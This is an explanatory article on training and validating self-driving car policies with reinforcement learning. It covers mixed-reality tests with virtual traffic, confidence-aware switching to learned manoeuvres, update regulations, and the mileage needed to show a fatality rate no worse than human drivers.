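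Violations fell by 74% compared with constrained policy optimisation, but the return was somewhat lower. Ma and colleagues write in their abstract that the policy can learn without violating the actual safety constraints, which overstates their results. They acknowledge in the conclusion that violations still happened, and attribute them to the approximations used to solve the constrained problem. Their simple traffic model also assumed that other vehicles keep their speed, and it used information from the traffic simulator about which of them would turn.

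All of this training took place in simulation, and the real car, a Changan CS55, was used only for testing. Test regulations kept the researchers from using a six-lane intersection like the simulated one, so they used a two-lane one and tested nine traffic situations, three for each direction of travel. The car slowed, stopped, accelerated or steered around other vehicles, depending on the situation. Even nine successes in nine independent tests would be compatible with a failure rate of 28%.

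### A real car among virtual vehicles

The other vehicles in that test were virtual. The car sent its position to a computer, which placed a copy of it in a simulated intersection, moved the simulated traffic and sent the traffic's positions back. The car then reacted as if those vehicles were on the road. The real intersection stayed empty, so if the car made a wrong decision, any collision with another vehicle would be simulated.

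This arrangement replaces the simulated car with a real one but still simulates other road users. The brakes, tyres and steering delays are real, so the test exposes errors in the vehicle model. The behaviour of other drivers is still only as realistic as the traffic model. If the car receives their positions directly, the test also leaves out perception, because virtual vehicles do not appear in the car's camera images.

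Virtual traffic can also be made far more dangerous than traffic on a normal road. According to Tsinghua University, Shuo Feng and fellow researchers developed a way to multiply the number of adverse events in a test, and tried it with a real car on a test track among simulated vehicles. They train the simulated vehicles with reinforcement learning, and Feng's dense learning method concentrates that training on the rare moments that matter for safety.

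A test full of dangerous drivers exaggerates the crash rate, so testers have to correct for it. If a dangerous cut-in happens once in 10,000 encounters on real roads but once in ten in the test, each crash it causes should count as a thousandth of a crash. If 1,000 test encounters produce 100 cut-ins and five crashes, the estimated rate on real roads is five crashes per million encounters. Ordinary driving would need 200,000 encounters to produce one such crash on average.

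However, the accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumed frequency of cut-ins. If cut-ins are twice as common as assumed, crashes will be twice as common as estimated. The estimate also omits any hazard that the traffic model can't produce.

In *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a controller trained first on virtual vehicles in CARLA and then on data from small physical robots that shared the testbed with virtual vehicles. It started from a stable conventional controller, and at each traffic density its training settled after two updates. In principle, a full-size car on a large, empty track could learn about its own brakes and tyres in the same way, and any collisions with other road users would be virtual. It would still need protection against rolling over or leaving the track, and what it learned about how people drive would still come from a simulator.

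### Learning only where the evidence is strong

A car that already has an adequate driving policy can build on it instead of learning from scratch. In *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) combine a learned policy with a rule-based one. The learned policy takes control only when the rule-based policy seems to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy is high. They estimate this confidence with the central limit theorem, which describes how the error of an average shrinks as more data is collected.

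In a simplified version, suppose the rule-based policy is worth 10 points in some situation and a learned manoeuvre has averaged 12, with a standard deviation of 8. After 16 tries, the standard error is $8/\sqrt{16}=2$. The lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence range is $12-1.645\times2$, or 8.7, which is below 10, so the car uses the rule-based policy. After 64 tries, the standard error is 1 and the lower end is 10.4, so the car uses the learned manoeuvre.

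In *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) developed this into a method meant to guarantee that more training never makes the car worse. The car learns from data collected as it drives and doesn't need long training beforehand. They report that the method matched or outperformed the default policy at every stage, in simulation and on an experimental vehicle. They also demonstrated it at the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing. According to China Daily, Cao told reporters that performance kept rising with mileage and data.

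Developers can record a drive, update the policy while the car is parked and then send the car out again, so a policy can improve from driving data without changing mid-drive. The Olympic demonstration is therefore good evidence that a policy built to improve from driving data can run on a real car, but not necessarily that the car changed its behaviour while moving.

The guarantee is also relative to the default policy, so if that policy is unsafe in some situation, matching it does not make the car safe. Any confidence estimate of this kind can miss rare disasters too. A manoeuvre that causes a crash once in 1,000 tries has a 94% chance of getting through 64 tries without one. Its recorded average would then look excellent and its spread small, so the car would switch to it despite the risk of a crash.

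### Updates between drives

Companies seem to improve their driving policies mostly in separate rounds. According to Hu and colleagues, developers often leave a deployed policy fixed until they retrain it on collected data. The researchers add that deployed systems often rely on carefully engineered software and fallback controllers for routine driving, so the learned policy is only one of the things keeping the car safe.

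*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) cites a Waymo method that combines imitation learning with soft actor-critic and uses more than 100,000 miles of real-world driving data. The method uses recordings of driving on real roads, but its trial and error happens elsewhere.

Developers can use failures on the road to train the next version of a driving policy. In a study from Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company Didi, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute most disengagements, in which the driver takes over from the automated system, to failures of the policy. They found, however, that training directly on the raw disengagement data does not consistently improve a policy.

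The scarcity of disengagements is probably part of the reason. Zhou and colleagues cite an American average of one disengagement per 47,000 km, or about 21 cases in a million kilometres of fleet driving. Developers also can't observe what would have happened without a takeover, and a policy trained heavily on a few unusual situations can get worse at ordinary ones. They can get more out of each case by moving the surrounding vehicles to create variants in which the original action would have been safe and others in which it would not, but this means building a small simulator again.

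Rules on software updates also favour fixed versions. UN Regulation No. 156, which applies in places including the European Union and Japan, requires manufacturers to have a controlled process for managing updates. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects systems covered by the vehicle's type approval and, if it does, get the approval authority's agreement. A policy that adjusted itself every few seconds of driving would be very hard to fit into this process, because each adjustment would create a version that nobody had assessed. Overnight retraining followed by tests and a normal release would fit much more easily.

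### How many miles without a death

A company would like to show that its policy is at least as safe as a human driver, however the policy was trained. Showing this for fatal crashes takes an enormous amount of driving. Kalra and Paddock made the calculation well known in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If deaths occur independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of driving $M$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda M}$. To show with 95% confidence that a car's rate is no higher than the human rate, this chance must be at most 5% for a car that is exactly as dangerous as a human driver:

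$$M=\frac{\ln 20}{\lambda}=\frac{2.996}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\ \text{million miles}.$$

A fleet of 500 cars, each driving 12 hours a day at an average of 20 mph, would need more than six years to drive the required distance. One death during that time would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Showing an improvement takes even more driving. If the car's true death rate is 20% below the human rate, the fleet must drive about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of distinguishing the difference from random variation at the same confidence level. Human drivers would cause about 54 deaths over that distance.

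Baidu drives 700,000 km (435,000 miles) to test each new version. An average human driver has a 99.5% chance of covering that distance without a death, and a driver ten times as dangerous still has a 95% chance, so tests of this length can't establish a fatality rate. They can expose frequent faults, and the safety operator's interventions give developers much more data than deaths would.

Waymo's record is far longer, at nearly 200 million driverless miles by early 2026. Over that distance, human drivers would average about two deaths and have an 11% chance of none, so even a record without any deaths would not have met the 95% standard. The human average also covers every kind of road, driver and vehicle, while robotaxis work in selected areas, so a fair comparison would have to match those conditions.

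Companies can get results sooner by counting less serious crashes, which are far more common, as in the calculation for small-vehicle trials. But a policy that has fewer minor collisions may not have proportionally fewer fatal ones. Strictly speaking, the mileage is also evidence only about the version of the software that was driving. After retraining a policy, its developers have to argue that the old miles still count, and if a car learned continuously on the road, they would have to do so after every update.
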